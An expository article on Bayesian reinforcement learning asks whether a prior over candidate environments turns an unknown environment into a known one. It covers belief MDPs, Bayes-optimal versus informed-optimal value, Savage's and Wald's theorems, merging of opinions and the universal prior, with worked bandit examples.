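# Does a prior over environments turn an unknown environment into a known one?

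## Known environments, unknown environments and priors

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards from its environment, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. If it starts with a correct description of how the environment responds, finding the best behaviour is a calculation, though perhaps a very long one. If it lacks such a description, it can list the descriptions it considers possible and give each one a probability. This assignment is called a *prior*. Averaging the descriptions, weighted by their probabilities, produces another complete description, which the agent knows exactly because it computed the average itself. A prior therefore seems to turn an unknown environment into a known one, but researchers disagree about how much this achieves.

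### Agents, environments and value

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets up the problem with few assumptions. At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a robot, the actions are motor commands, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The *history* is the list of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history (or a probability for each action, if the policy is random). An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given any history and action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history.

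Under these definitions, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. The model is often false for real machines. A robot, for example, is physically part of the world it acts in, and its computations happen inside that world. Leike adopts the model anyway, as does most AI research.

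An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are no use for ranking policies. The usual remedy is *discounting*: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν is then

V(π, ν) = the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when π acts in ν,

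where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of the size of the effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Either way, the far future hardly counts. With γ = 0.9, 99% of the total weight falls on the first 44 steps, and information that pays off only after that is worth very little to the agent.

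If rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, then every environment has at least one policy with the highest possible value, though such a policy may be hard to find.

### Solving a known environment

Histories grow without limit, which makes them awkward to plan with. Much of the theory deals with a simpler kind of environment, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and the current action. That observation is called the *state*. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move, and a discount factor.

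For a known MDP, the highest achievable value V\*(s) from each state s satisfies *Bellman's equation*:

V\*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)],

with the sum running over next states s′. In words, a state is worth what the best action brings in immediately plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. V\* appears on both sides, but this does no harm. One can start from any guess, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses close in on a single solution. A policy that always picks the maximising action is optimal.

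Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a corridor of three cells: left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, after which nothing more can happen, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell the agent should step right, so

V\*(middle) = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.9 · V\*(middle),

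which gives 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation for the left-hand cell gives about 0.857. The agent can work all of this out before it takes a single step in the corridor. It does need to know the 0.8, though, and where the reward is.

### Planning and learning

Leike uses *planning* to mean finding an optimal policy when the true environment is known. That policy is clearly defined mathematically, but finding even a reasonable policy with limited computation is difficult. In *learning*, the true environment is unknown and the agent has to find out about it by acting in it, which Leike regards as fundamentally harder. With unlimited computing power, chess and Go would be trivial, because a computer could search the whole game tree. The general learning problem would still be hard, because an agent cannot work out which environment it is in by computation alone.

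Learning is awkward because the agent's own choices determine what data it gets. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) treat this as the main difference between reinforcement learning and other kinds of machine learning in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that visits only a small part of its environment may decide badly because it knows only that part, while an agent that keeps looking elsewhere gives up rewards it could have had. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Some exploration also does permanent damage. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff may be unable to use what it learned.

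The designer can solve Bellman's equation directly for a known MDP of manageable size, but an agent without the transition rule has to work from samples of experience. Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction that is valid for planning "need not be usable for learning", and calls this the most common source of confusion in the area. His example is teams of agents, where an exact reduction exists but using it requires transition and observation probabilities that a learner lacks.

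### Prior, posterior and mixture

A prior offers a way to bring learning back to planning. Suppose the agent has a list of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a prior probability w(ν), with the probabilities adding up to 1. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), where ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h).

Here ν(h) is the probability that candidate ν gives to the percepts in h, assuming the agent takes the actions in h, and the sum runs over all candidates. Candidates that gave high probability to what happened gain weight. A candidate that gave it probability zero falls to zero weight permanently, and one with a prior of zero can never gain weight.

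The ξ in the denominator is the *mixture environment*. After history h and action a, it assigns the next percept e the probability

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a),

which is the average of the candidates' predictions under the current posterior. This meets the definition of an environment in full: it takes any history and any action and returns a probability for every percept. The list of candidates may be infinite, provided one can number its members. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced, takes essentially every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with short programs (some versions of this prior lead it badly astray).

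A machine with two levers shows how the mixture behaves. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. Lever B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent assigns the first possibility a probability of 0.2. In the mixture environment, the first pull of B gives 1 with probability 0.2, and every later pull of B gives the same reward as the first. Each candidate environment is an MDP with a single state and no memory, but in the mixture the probability that B gives a reward depends on the results of earlier pulls. Averaging MDPs therefore does not always give another MDP over the same states. The standard fix is to include the agent's current belief in the state.

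### Two yardsticks for a policy

There are now two things one could mean by a good policy. One is high value under the prior, which is the same as high value in the mixture environment. Leike shows that this is simply the weighted average of the policy's values in the candidates:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

A policy that maximises this quantity is *Bayes-optimal*. The other measure is value in the true environment. A policy that maximises that value is *informed-optimal*, meaning it is the policy an agent would follow if it knew which candidate was the true one.

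On the two-lever machine with γ = 0.9, pulling A forever is worth 5, and pulling B forever is worth 10 if B pays. Suppose an agent tries B once, then stays with B if it pays and switches to A if it doesn't. The agent gets 10 if B pays. If B is dead, the agent gets 4.5 because its first pull earns nothing.

| Policy | Value if B pays | Value if B is dead | Average, prior 0.2 on "B pays" | Average, prior 0.05 on "B pays" |
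|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try B once, keep what works | 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.775 |
| Always pull A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Informed-optimal (knows which it is) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5.25 |

With a prior of 0.2, the Bayes-optimal policy tries B first because of what the pull reveals, even though the expected payment from that pull is only 0.2, compared with a certain 0.5 from A. The policy's value is 5.6, which is less than the average of 6 that an agent would get if it were told the true environment before it started. Leike proves that the best value in the mixture can equal the average of the best values in the candidates but never exceed it.

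With a prior of 0.05 the Bayes-optimal policy never touches B. If B does pay, the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10, and no evidence ever arrives to correct it. Measured against its prior it has made no mistake, and measured against the true environment it has thrown away half of what was available. (The switch comes at a prior of 1/11.)

Leike is not satisfied with either yardstick as a definition of solving the learning problem. An agent that has to learn which environment it is in cannot act from the first step as though it already knew, and no single policy is informed-optimal in every candidate environment. Bayes-optimality is achievable in principle, but it depends on the choice of prior, which Leike considers too subjective for a general standard.

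### Hidden states and unknown rules

In some problems the agent knows the rules but cannot see the state. For example, it may have to find its way through a familiar maze where many corridors look alike. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) models such problems. It is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state, and the probability of each observation given the state is known.

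The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sensor reports which of two rooms contains an object, and it is right 85% of the time. The agent starts at 50–50. One reading of "left" moves its belief in the left room to 0.85, and a second moves it to about 0.97. The agent can forget the individual readings and keep only the two probabilities. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965 that, in general, the belief captures everything in the history that matters for choosing well. The process whose states are beliefs is itself an MDP. The update rule is deterministic; as *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out, the next belief is uncertain only because the next observation is. The drawback is that there are infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are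 only two states.

An unknown transition rule can be treated the same way, as a hidden state that never changes. The object in the two-room example does not move, so the arithmetic stays the same if "left" and "right" stand for two candidate transition rules and the readings are the agent's experience of moving around. Murphy's example is a video game that generates a random level for each episode. The player can see where it is but has to infer the level's rules, which stay fixed during the episode. In general, the hidden state consists of both the physical state and the unknown rule. Murphy describes a solution to the resulting belief problem as the optimal solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, where "optimal" means Bayes-optimal.

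The mixture of environments defined by a prior can be treated as a single environment that the agent knows completely, but views differ on what this leaves unknown. One view is that the agent only has to compute a plan, and that what holds for known environments holds for the mixture. Another is that the agent can count on doing well in the true environment only if its prior gave that environment some probability. Others object to relying on any single prior, and look for policies whose guarantees hold across a range of environments, however an agent might have weighted them.

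## The case that a prior makes the environment known

On this view, an agent that knows its mixture environment knows everything it needs to plan. Asmuth and Littman (2012) defend the strongest version in *Learning is planning*. They hold that acting Bayes-optimally in an unknown MDP is the same as acting optimally in a known MDP whose states include the agent's belief, so that learning and planning "become simply planning".

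### The belief process

Suppose an agent knows the states, actions and rewards of an MDP but not its transition rule. The agent has a list of candidate rules ν and currently assigns each a probability w(ν). A *hyperstate* is the pair (s, w), where s is the agent's current state and w is its belief about the transition rule. The *belief process*, also called the Bayes-adaptive MDP, has hyperstates as its states. We can build its transition rule in two steps.

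The first step settles where the agent lands. Each candidate gives the next state s′ a probability ν(s′ | s, a), and the agent averages these as in the mixture environment:

P(s′ | s, w, a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(s′ | s, a).

The second step settles what the agent will believe once it gets there. Bayes' rule fixes this completely:

w′(ν) = w(ν) · ν(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, w, a).

Under action a, the process moves from (s, w) to (s′, w′) with probability P(s′ | s, w, a), where w′ is the belief the agent reaches by updating w after the transition to s′. Any other pairing of a new state with a new belief has probability zero. The update is part of the dynamics, whereas most descriptions of learning treat it as something the agent does between decisions. If the rewards are unknown too, each candidate environment also specifies reward probabilities, and the agent also updates on the reward it receives.

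Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling*, explain that this process is Markov because the current hyperstate, the action and the next physical state together determine the next belief. Two histories that end in the same state with the same belief w therefore give the same probabilities for what follows any sequence of actions. Histories that share only the physical state may not, which was the problem with averaging the two-lever machines.

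Bellman's equation then applies as it would to any MDP:

V\*(s, w) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, w, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′, w′)].

The agent knows every term in this equation, since the candidates are its own list and w is its own belief. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) write in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the dynamics of the belief process are known, so one can in principle solve it. Grover and colleagues prove that this solution is correct by showing that working backwards through the hyperstates gives the same value as searching over all policies for the highest prior-weighted average. The resulting policy is a fixed function of the hyperstate, but it is still adaptive in the ordinary sense, because the agent may act differently on its second visit to a state than on its first.

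An agent can store its whole belief over infinitely many candidate rules as a table of counts, with one count for each combination of state, action and next state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes this usual method, which relies on a family of priors called Dirichlet distributions. The predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total for that state and action. When the agent sees a transition, it adds one to the matching count.

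Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, illustrate this with two states and two actions. In each state, each action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to the other state, so there are four unknown probabilities, each like the bias of a coin. Suppose the agent starts with counts of (1, 1) for all four. It gives probability 1/2 to staying put if it takes action 1 in state 1. If it does stay, the counts for that coin become (2, 1) and the probability rises to 2/3. If it jumps, the counts become (1, 2) and the agent is now in state 2, where it faces different coins. Nine numbers, the state and eight counts, contain everything relevant to its choices. (The number of possible hyperstates grows very fast as the agent looks further ahead, which makes the process expensive to solve.)

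### Where the construction came from

The oldest problem of this type has no physical state. In 1933 the biostatistician William Thompson asked how to assign patients to treatments while results were still coming in. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), this was the first statement of the *two-armed bandit* problem, in which one chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown success rates to get as many successes as possible. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem absorbed a great deal of Allied analysts' energy during the Second World War.

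Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision, gave researchers a way to approach the problem. Jacko credits Bellman with first treating it in Bayesian decision theory, in 1956. In Bellman's model, an agent chooses forever between an option with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate, and future rewards are discounted. Gluss extended the model to two unknown options in 1962. Two years later, Steck ran the calculation on a Univac 1105 computer, cutting it off after 25 choices.

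Accounts differ over who took the step from bandits to MDPs. Duff and Barto credit Bellman and Kalaba, who in 1959 defined the state as the physical state paired with an "information pattern" that summarises what the past reveals about the dynamics. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues begin with Feldbaum's 1961 work on *dual control*, the branch of control engineering in which an input both steers a system and reveals how it responds. Grover and colleagues begin with Edward Silver in 1963 and J. J. Martin, whose book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* appeared in 1967.

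*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) deals with hidden states rather than unknown rules. Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), is about how to compute solutions, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite it for the Bayes-adaptive MDP model. The underlying idea was more than forty years old by 2002, as Duff's earlier paper with Barto makes clear.

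### Two pulls

Bellman's problem of 1956 becomes small enough to solve by hand if the agent has only two pulls and no discounting. A safe machine pays 0.6 every time. A second machine pays either 1 or nothing. It pays 1 with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the agent gives each possibility a prior of 1/2. A hyperstate consists of the agent's probability that the second machine is good and the number of pulls left, since there is no physical state to track.

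If the agent has one pull left and a belief of 1/2, the unknown machine succeeds with average probability 0.55. That is less than 0.6, so the agent should play safe.

With two pulls left, playing safe first teaches the agent nothing. It will play safe again, for a total of 1.2. Suppose it tries the unknown machine first instead. The pull succeeds with probability 0.55, and in that case the probability that the machine is good rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. The machine's mean rises to 0.773, and the agent stays with it. If the pull fails, which has probability 0.45, the probability of a good machine drops to 0.111 and the mean to 0.278, so the agent switches to the safe machine. The value of trying the unknown machine first is therefore

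0.55 + 0.55 · 0.773 + 0.45 · 0.6 = 1.245.

The agent first pulls the machine with the lower expected payment. It gives up 0.05 on that pull but gains 0.095 on the second, because it can base its second choice on the first result.

### Exploring without a rule for exploring

Bellman's equation adds the immediate payment to V\* at the next hyperstate, which includes the value of what the first pull reveals, in the same units as the payments. The calculation has no separate instruction to explore, such as a novelty bonus or a quota of random pulls. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) point out in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that the theory does not classify actions as exploring or exploiting. An observer may label them afterwards, according to how uncertain their consequences were.

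The calculation also determines how much the agent explores. With one pull left, the agent tries the unknown machine only if it assigns a probability above 0.571 to that machine being good. With two pulls left, the threshold falls to 0.457. Information is worth more when more pulls remain, and it would be worth less if the safe machine had a higher payout. A designer writing an exploration rule by hand would have to anticipate these effects to get the rule right.

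One popular shortcut ignores the value of information. The agent replaces the uncertain transition rule with its current average, plans as though that average were the truth, takes one action, updates the average and repeats. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. Duff and Barto trace it to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who had already noticed that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, the agent may never collect the information that would show otherwise. In the example of the two machines, the shortcut treats the unknown machine as one that pays 0.55 forever, so the agent keeps playing the safe machine and learns nothing, even with a thousand pulls ahead of it. The Bayes-optimal agent also uses 0.55 for the next pull, but its plan accounts for how the average could change after that, while certainty equivalence plans as though the average were fixed.

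*Thompson sampling* keeps some of the uncertainty. The agent draws one candidate at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that candidate, and draws again later. Guez and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a corridor with a reward at one end. The agent starts in the middle, x steps from either end, and gives each end probability 1/2 of holding the reward. It sees no clue on the way. The Bayes-optimal agent walks to one end and turns round if the reward isn't there. An agent that draws a new candidate at every step keeps changing direction at random, and needs x² steps on average to reach an end. With x = 10, it takes 100 steps on average, while the Bayes-optimal agent reaches an end in 10. Drawing less often fixes the problem here, but Guez and colleagues give another example in which an agent that does this still performs badly when rewards are discounted.

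### What the informed agent would have earned

The reduction preserves optimality under the prior, but defenders of this view accept that the Bayes-optimal value can still be lower than the informed-optimal value. An agent told which kind of machine it faced would collect 1.8 from a good one and otherwise take 1.2 from the safe machine, for an average of 1.5. The Bayes-optimal agent averages 1.245.

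| Policy | Value if the machine is good | Value if it is bad | Average at prior 1/2 | Bayes-optimal if the prior on "good" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | below 0.457 |
| Try the unknown machine, stay only if it pays | 1.77 | 0.72 | 1.245 | between 0.457 and 0.914 |
| Always the unknown machine | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | above 0.914 |
| Safe first, then the unknown machine | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.15 | never |
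| Informed-optimal | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | (not available) |

The Bayes-optimal agent loses much more when the machine is bad than when it is good. If the machine is good, the agent earns 1.77 of a possible 1.8, losing 0.03 because it sometimes switches to the safe machine after an unlucky first pull. If the machine is bad, it earns 0.72 of a possible 1.2. Most of that loss comes from the first pull, and the rest from the one time in five that the bad machine pays out and the agent stays with it. At even odds, experimenting has the higher expected reward, but when the machine is bad, an agent that never experimented would have earned the full 1.2.

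Guez and colleagues state in their earlier paper that, in any given environment, the Bayes-optimal policy earns at most what the informed-optimal policy earns. Their example of equality is a prior that puts all its weight on the true environment. It follows that the two values, averaged over the prior, are equal exactly when a single policy is informed-optimal in every environment to which the prior gives weight. Suppose the unknown machine succeeded with probability 0.9 or 0.7. The agent would not know which, but it would play that machine either way, so its uncertainty would not lower its expected reward.

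Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, adds a floor to the ceiling that Leike proved:

average informed-optimal value ≥ Bayes-optimal value ≥ value of the certainty-equivalent policy.

In the two-machine problem, the inequality is 1.5 ≥ 1.245 ≥ 1.2. The upper bound holds because the informed agent can choose a different policy for each environment, while the uninformed agent must choose one policy for all of them, which can respond to observations only after they are made. The lower bound holds because the Bayes-optimal agent could have chosen the certainty-equivalent policy. The difference of 0.255 between the first two numbers is also the most reward the agent should give up, before its first pull, to learn which machine it has. A third pull would raise the Bayes-optimal value to about 1.96 and the informed average to 2.25, so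 the loss per pull would drop from 0.13 to 0.10.

### Why act on a prior at all

So far we have assumed that the agent has a prior. Two theorems from mid-twentieth-century statistics are the main philosophical reasons to think that a reasonable agent will act as though it had one.

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived probabilities from preferences. A *state of the world* settles everything the agent is uncertain about, and an *act* assigns an outcome to each state. For the two machines, a state would fix which kind of machine it is and how every pull would turn out, and an act would be a policy. Savage requires the agent's ranking of acts to be complete and free of cycles. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's choice between them may depend only on their outcomes when the event occurs (the *sure-thing principle*).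 The agent's ranking of prizes must not depend on which event they are tied to, and which of two events the agent would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The remaining, more technical conditions rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything, require that the states can be divided finely enough, and extend the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there are a probability function P over states of the world and a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility under P. P is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent need not have thought about probabilities, since an observer could recover them from its choices.

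The sure-thing principle also applies to planning. If two policies both try the unknown machine first and both play safe after a failure, they differ only in what they do after a success, so the principle lets the agent compare them on that alone. An agent planning with Bellman's equation relies on the same separation when it solves each branch of the future on its own and then combines the answers.

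The theorem does not imply that utility is a discounted sum of rewards, which reinforcement learning has to assume separately. It also does not restrict which P the agent has. Savage meant the theory for "small worlds", in which the agent can list all the relevant possibilities beforehand, and critics emphasize this limitation.

Abraham Wald derived priors differently, from weaker assumptions about the agent, in work he collected in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). One policy *dominates* another if its value is at least as high in every candidate environment and higher in at least one. An agent that knows the value of each policy in each environment has an obvious reason not to choose a dominated policy, whatever it thinks about probability. Wald's complete-class theorem states that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of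 policies that are.

The case of two candidate environments shows why an undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values in the two environments. The agent can also reach any point between these by choosing between policies at random, so the available points fill a convex polygon. An undominated policy lies on the polygon's upper right edge, where a straight line can be drawn through its point with the whole polygon on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for the two environments. Scaled to add up to 1, those weights are a prior for which the policy is Bayes-optimal.

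The policy in the fourth row of the table has no such prior. It plays safe first and then tries the unknown machine, earning 1.5 in the good case and 0.8 in the bad one. No other fixed policy dominates it, but a random mixture of two of them does. An agent that follows "try the unknown machine, stay only if it pays" with probability 0.53, and "always safe" otherwise, earns about 1.5 in the good case and 0.95 in the bad one. Leaving the experiment until the last pull makes no sense, because the result can no longer inform a later choice. The theorem reflects this even though it doesn't mention information.

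The clause about limits matters when there are infinitely many environments. The standard example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with squared error as the loss. No rule dominates the sample average, but the sample average is not Bayes-optimal for any prior whose probabilities add up to 1. It is the limit of the Bayes-optimal estimates for wider and wider priors.

Being undominated is also a weak requirement, since "always safe" and "always the unknown machine" both meet it. Wald's theorem is still a reply to anyone who hopes to do without priors, because it shows that if their policy is undominated, it is optimal under some prior or close to a policy that is.

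### The complaint that priors are subjective

The usual reply to Leike's complaint about subjective priors is that an agent can do no better than its information allows. The agent cannot follow the policy in the informed-optimal row of the table, and judging it against 1.5 faults it for lacking information it was never given. Any policy it can follow that does better than the Bayes-optimal one in the good case does worse in the bad case, and vice versa, so choosing a policy requires deciding how much to give up in one case for a gain in the other. If the designer programs the agent to play safe without naming a prior, the agent behaves exactly like one that gives the good machine a probability below 0.457.

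Defenders add that a prior lets a designer use real knowledge about the environment. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop learning which products to suggest. The shopkeeper already knows that a customer who has put one brand in the basket probably likes that brand, and a prior can include this from the start. Asmuth and Littman compare this approach with methods that guarantee good performance in every possible MDP. Those methods explore more than most problems require, and a designer who wants to exploit special structure usually has to invent a new algorithm. With a prior, the designer can describe the structure and keep largely the same planner.

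A useful prior can be quite abstract. In their 2014 paper, Guez and colleagues tested agents on records of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and smell. The reward was 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one and 0 for ignoring one. Just over half were edible, so eating at random would lose about 4.6 per mushroom on average. The prior contained no facts about mushrooms, only the assumption that they come in some unknown number of kinds whose members resemble each other. An agent that approximated Bayes-optimal planning with this prior started without any examples and finished with a positive return, even though the records did not come from the process the prior described. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse. This is a single dataset, but it suggests that a prior can be useful even if its author did not guess the facts.

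The reply is less convincing when two agents have the same information but different priors. Suppose one agent assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the unknown machine being good, and the other assigns 0.45. The first tries the unknown machine and the second plays safe twice, and each is Bayes-optimal by its own prior. Savage accepted that his postulates permit this. He expected people with different priors to converge as evidence accumulated, which often happens when they observe the same data, but the agent that plays safe never sees any data from the unknown machine.

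## The case that the prior must include the true environment

Savage expected people with different priors to converge. This is a theorem when they observe the same data and, roughly, none of them has ruled out the truth beforehand. Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and others who study Bayesian learning treat this second condition as central. They accept that the mixture is an environment the agent knows completely. But knowing the mixture is only knowing one's own average opinion, and it becomes knowledge of the real environment only if the agent learns. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter asked when an agent that plans in the mixture eventually does as well as one that knew the truth from the start.

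### Dominance

Let μ be the true environment and w its prior weight. The mixture ξ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w · μ(h). So for every history h,

ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h).

The mixture then *dominates* μ, which is the formal meaning of having a grain of truth. If w is 0.01, the agent gives every event at least a hundredth of its true probability, whether the event is the next percept or the whole of the next century. Beliefs without this property can underestimate probabilities by much more. Someone convinced that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, makes a small error on each toss but gives a typical record of 1,000 tosses about one two-billionth of its true probability.

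Dominance also makes the agent unlikely to all but rule out the true environment μ. The posterior on μ is w · μ(h)/ξ(h), so it falls only when the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) rises. This ratio starts at 1, and if the percepts come from μ, its expected next value is never above its present one. The chance that such a ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k. The posterior on μ therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior, and at most a 0.1% chance of ever falling below a thousandth. It follows that, with probability 1, the posterior on μ does not fade to zero, a result that Hutter's proofs rely on.

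### Merging of opinions

Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

ln μ(h) − ln ξ(h) ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a history is a product of one factor per step, so the left-hand side is a sum with one term per step. Each term measures how much more probability μ assigned to the percept than the mixture did. No term is negative when averaged over the histories μ produces, because no forecast can score better than the true probabilities by this measure. These averages sum to at most ln(1/w), however many steps there are, so they must shrink to zero. The mixture's forecasts of the next percept therefore approach the true probabilities.

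David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result from a weaker assumption in 1962. They assumed *absolute continuity*, which means that any event the agent gives probability zero also has true probability zero. As Leike presents the theorem, the largest gap between the agent's probabilities and the true ones, over all events, then shrinks to zero with true probability 1 as data accumulate. This *merging of opinions* covers even events that concern the whole infinite future. For example, in a world where all ravens are black, an agent with a grain of truth becomes ever more certain that all ravens are black, although it only ever sees finitely many.

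Dominance implies absolute continuity, but the converse is false. Leike's counterexample is a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and is fair from then on. An agent that believes the coin is fair throughout underestimates the probability of a run of t heads by a factor of (3/4)ᵗ, which has no positive lower bound. But a tail eventually comes with probability 1, and the agent's predictions are correct from then on.

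An agent can give every finite history some probability and still fail to learn the true environment. Suppose a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the agent is convinced that it does so one-third of the time. The agent gives every finite sequence of tosses some probability, but it gives probability zero to heads making up most of the tosses in the long run, which is certain to happen, and it never learns. Leike also reports a near-converse by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Under a mild side condition, an agent whose opinions merge with the truth must have satisfied absolute continuity from the start.

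The theorem assumes little about the environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) emphasise that convergence holds even where the future differs from the past, without the usual assumption that the environment is Markov or stationary. Savage's expectation also follows, because two agents that both have a grain of truth and watch the same data each approach the truth, and therefore each other.

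### How many mistakes a prior costs

The number ln(1/w) measures how much a low prior weight w on the true environment can hurt the agent's predictions. Suppose a sequence has no noise and the agent always predicts the symbol it thinks most likely. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that probability from falling below w. If w is 1/1,000, the agent can make at most nine mistakes in total, because a tenth would bring the probability down to 1/1,024 or less.

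With noise, even a forecaster that knows the true rule makes mistakes, so we count only the extra ones. Leike proves that with two symbols, if the true probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most ln(1/w)/ε, where w is the prior probability of the true rule. If the true rule always gives one symbol a probability of 0.8, then ε is 0.3, and a prior of 1/1,000 means at most 6.9/0.3, or about 23, expected extra mistakes over all time.

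| Prior on the true rule | Most mistakes without noise | Most extra mistakes, on average, with an 80% predictable symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3 | 8 |
| 1/1,000 | 9 | 23 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 46 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 2,310 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

If the true probabilities can come close to 1/2, Leike's general bound on the extra mistakes grows with the square root of the number of mistakes the informed forecaster makes. The extra mistakes still become a vanishing share of the total as the total grows. These bounds limit how many mistakes happen but not when, so the ninth mistake could come on the tenth day or after a million years.

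### A prior over every computable environment

Since a tiny prior costs little and a zero prior can cost everything, the agent has good reason to make its list of candidates long. Hutter considers including every environment whatsoever, and says that this leads at best to negative results. He assumes instead that the environment has some structure, though we don't know which. A computer can only make use of structure that a program can describe, so he includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below. The weights are

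w(ν) ∝ 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This is the *universal prior*, and AIXI is the agent that is Bayes-optimal for it. An environment with a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits.

Ray Solomonoff had proposed the same idea for predicting sequences in 1964. It can be pictured as the chance that the universal machine, fed a program made of coin flips, produces output matching what the agent has seen. Each additional bit in a program halves the chance that the flips produce it. Leike gives two philosophical reasons for the choice. It follows Ockham's razor, because simple environments weigh more, and it follows Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that is consistent with the evidence. As the fourth row of the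 table shows, the forecaster makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a noise-free sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program.

The definition leaves open the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes every K by at most a constant, so the convergence results still hold. But the constant can be large, and every finite-time guarantee depends on it. A badly chosen machine only makes a forecaster slow to converge, but an agent that acts can fare much worse, because some machines give it a dogmatic prior.

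### The value of what the agent does

To apply these results to an agent that acts, we fix its policy π. The mixture then dominates the truth as before, so opinions about what π will bring merge with the truth. Value is an average of bounded rewards, so it can't be far off when the probabilities are nearly right. Leike proves that for any policy π and any true environment μ with positive prior,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0 with probability 1,

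where the values are those from history h onwards, and h grows as π acts in μ. This is *on-policy value convergence*. The agent learns what its own policy is worth.

The agent may learn nothing about policies other than the one it follows. On the two-lever machine, the agent that assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to B paying never pulls B. It expects a value of 5 from lever A and gets 5, so its estimate is exactly right from the first step, even if B would have paid twice as much.

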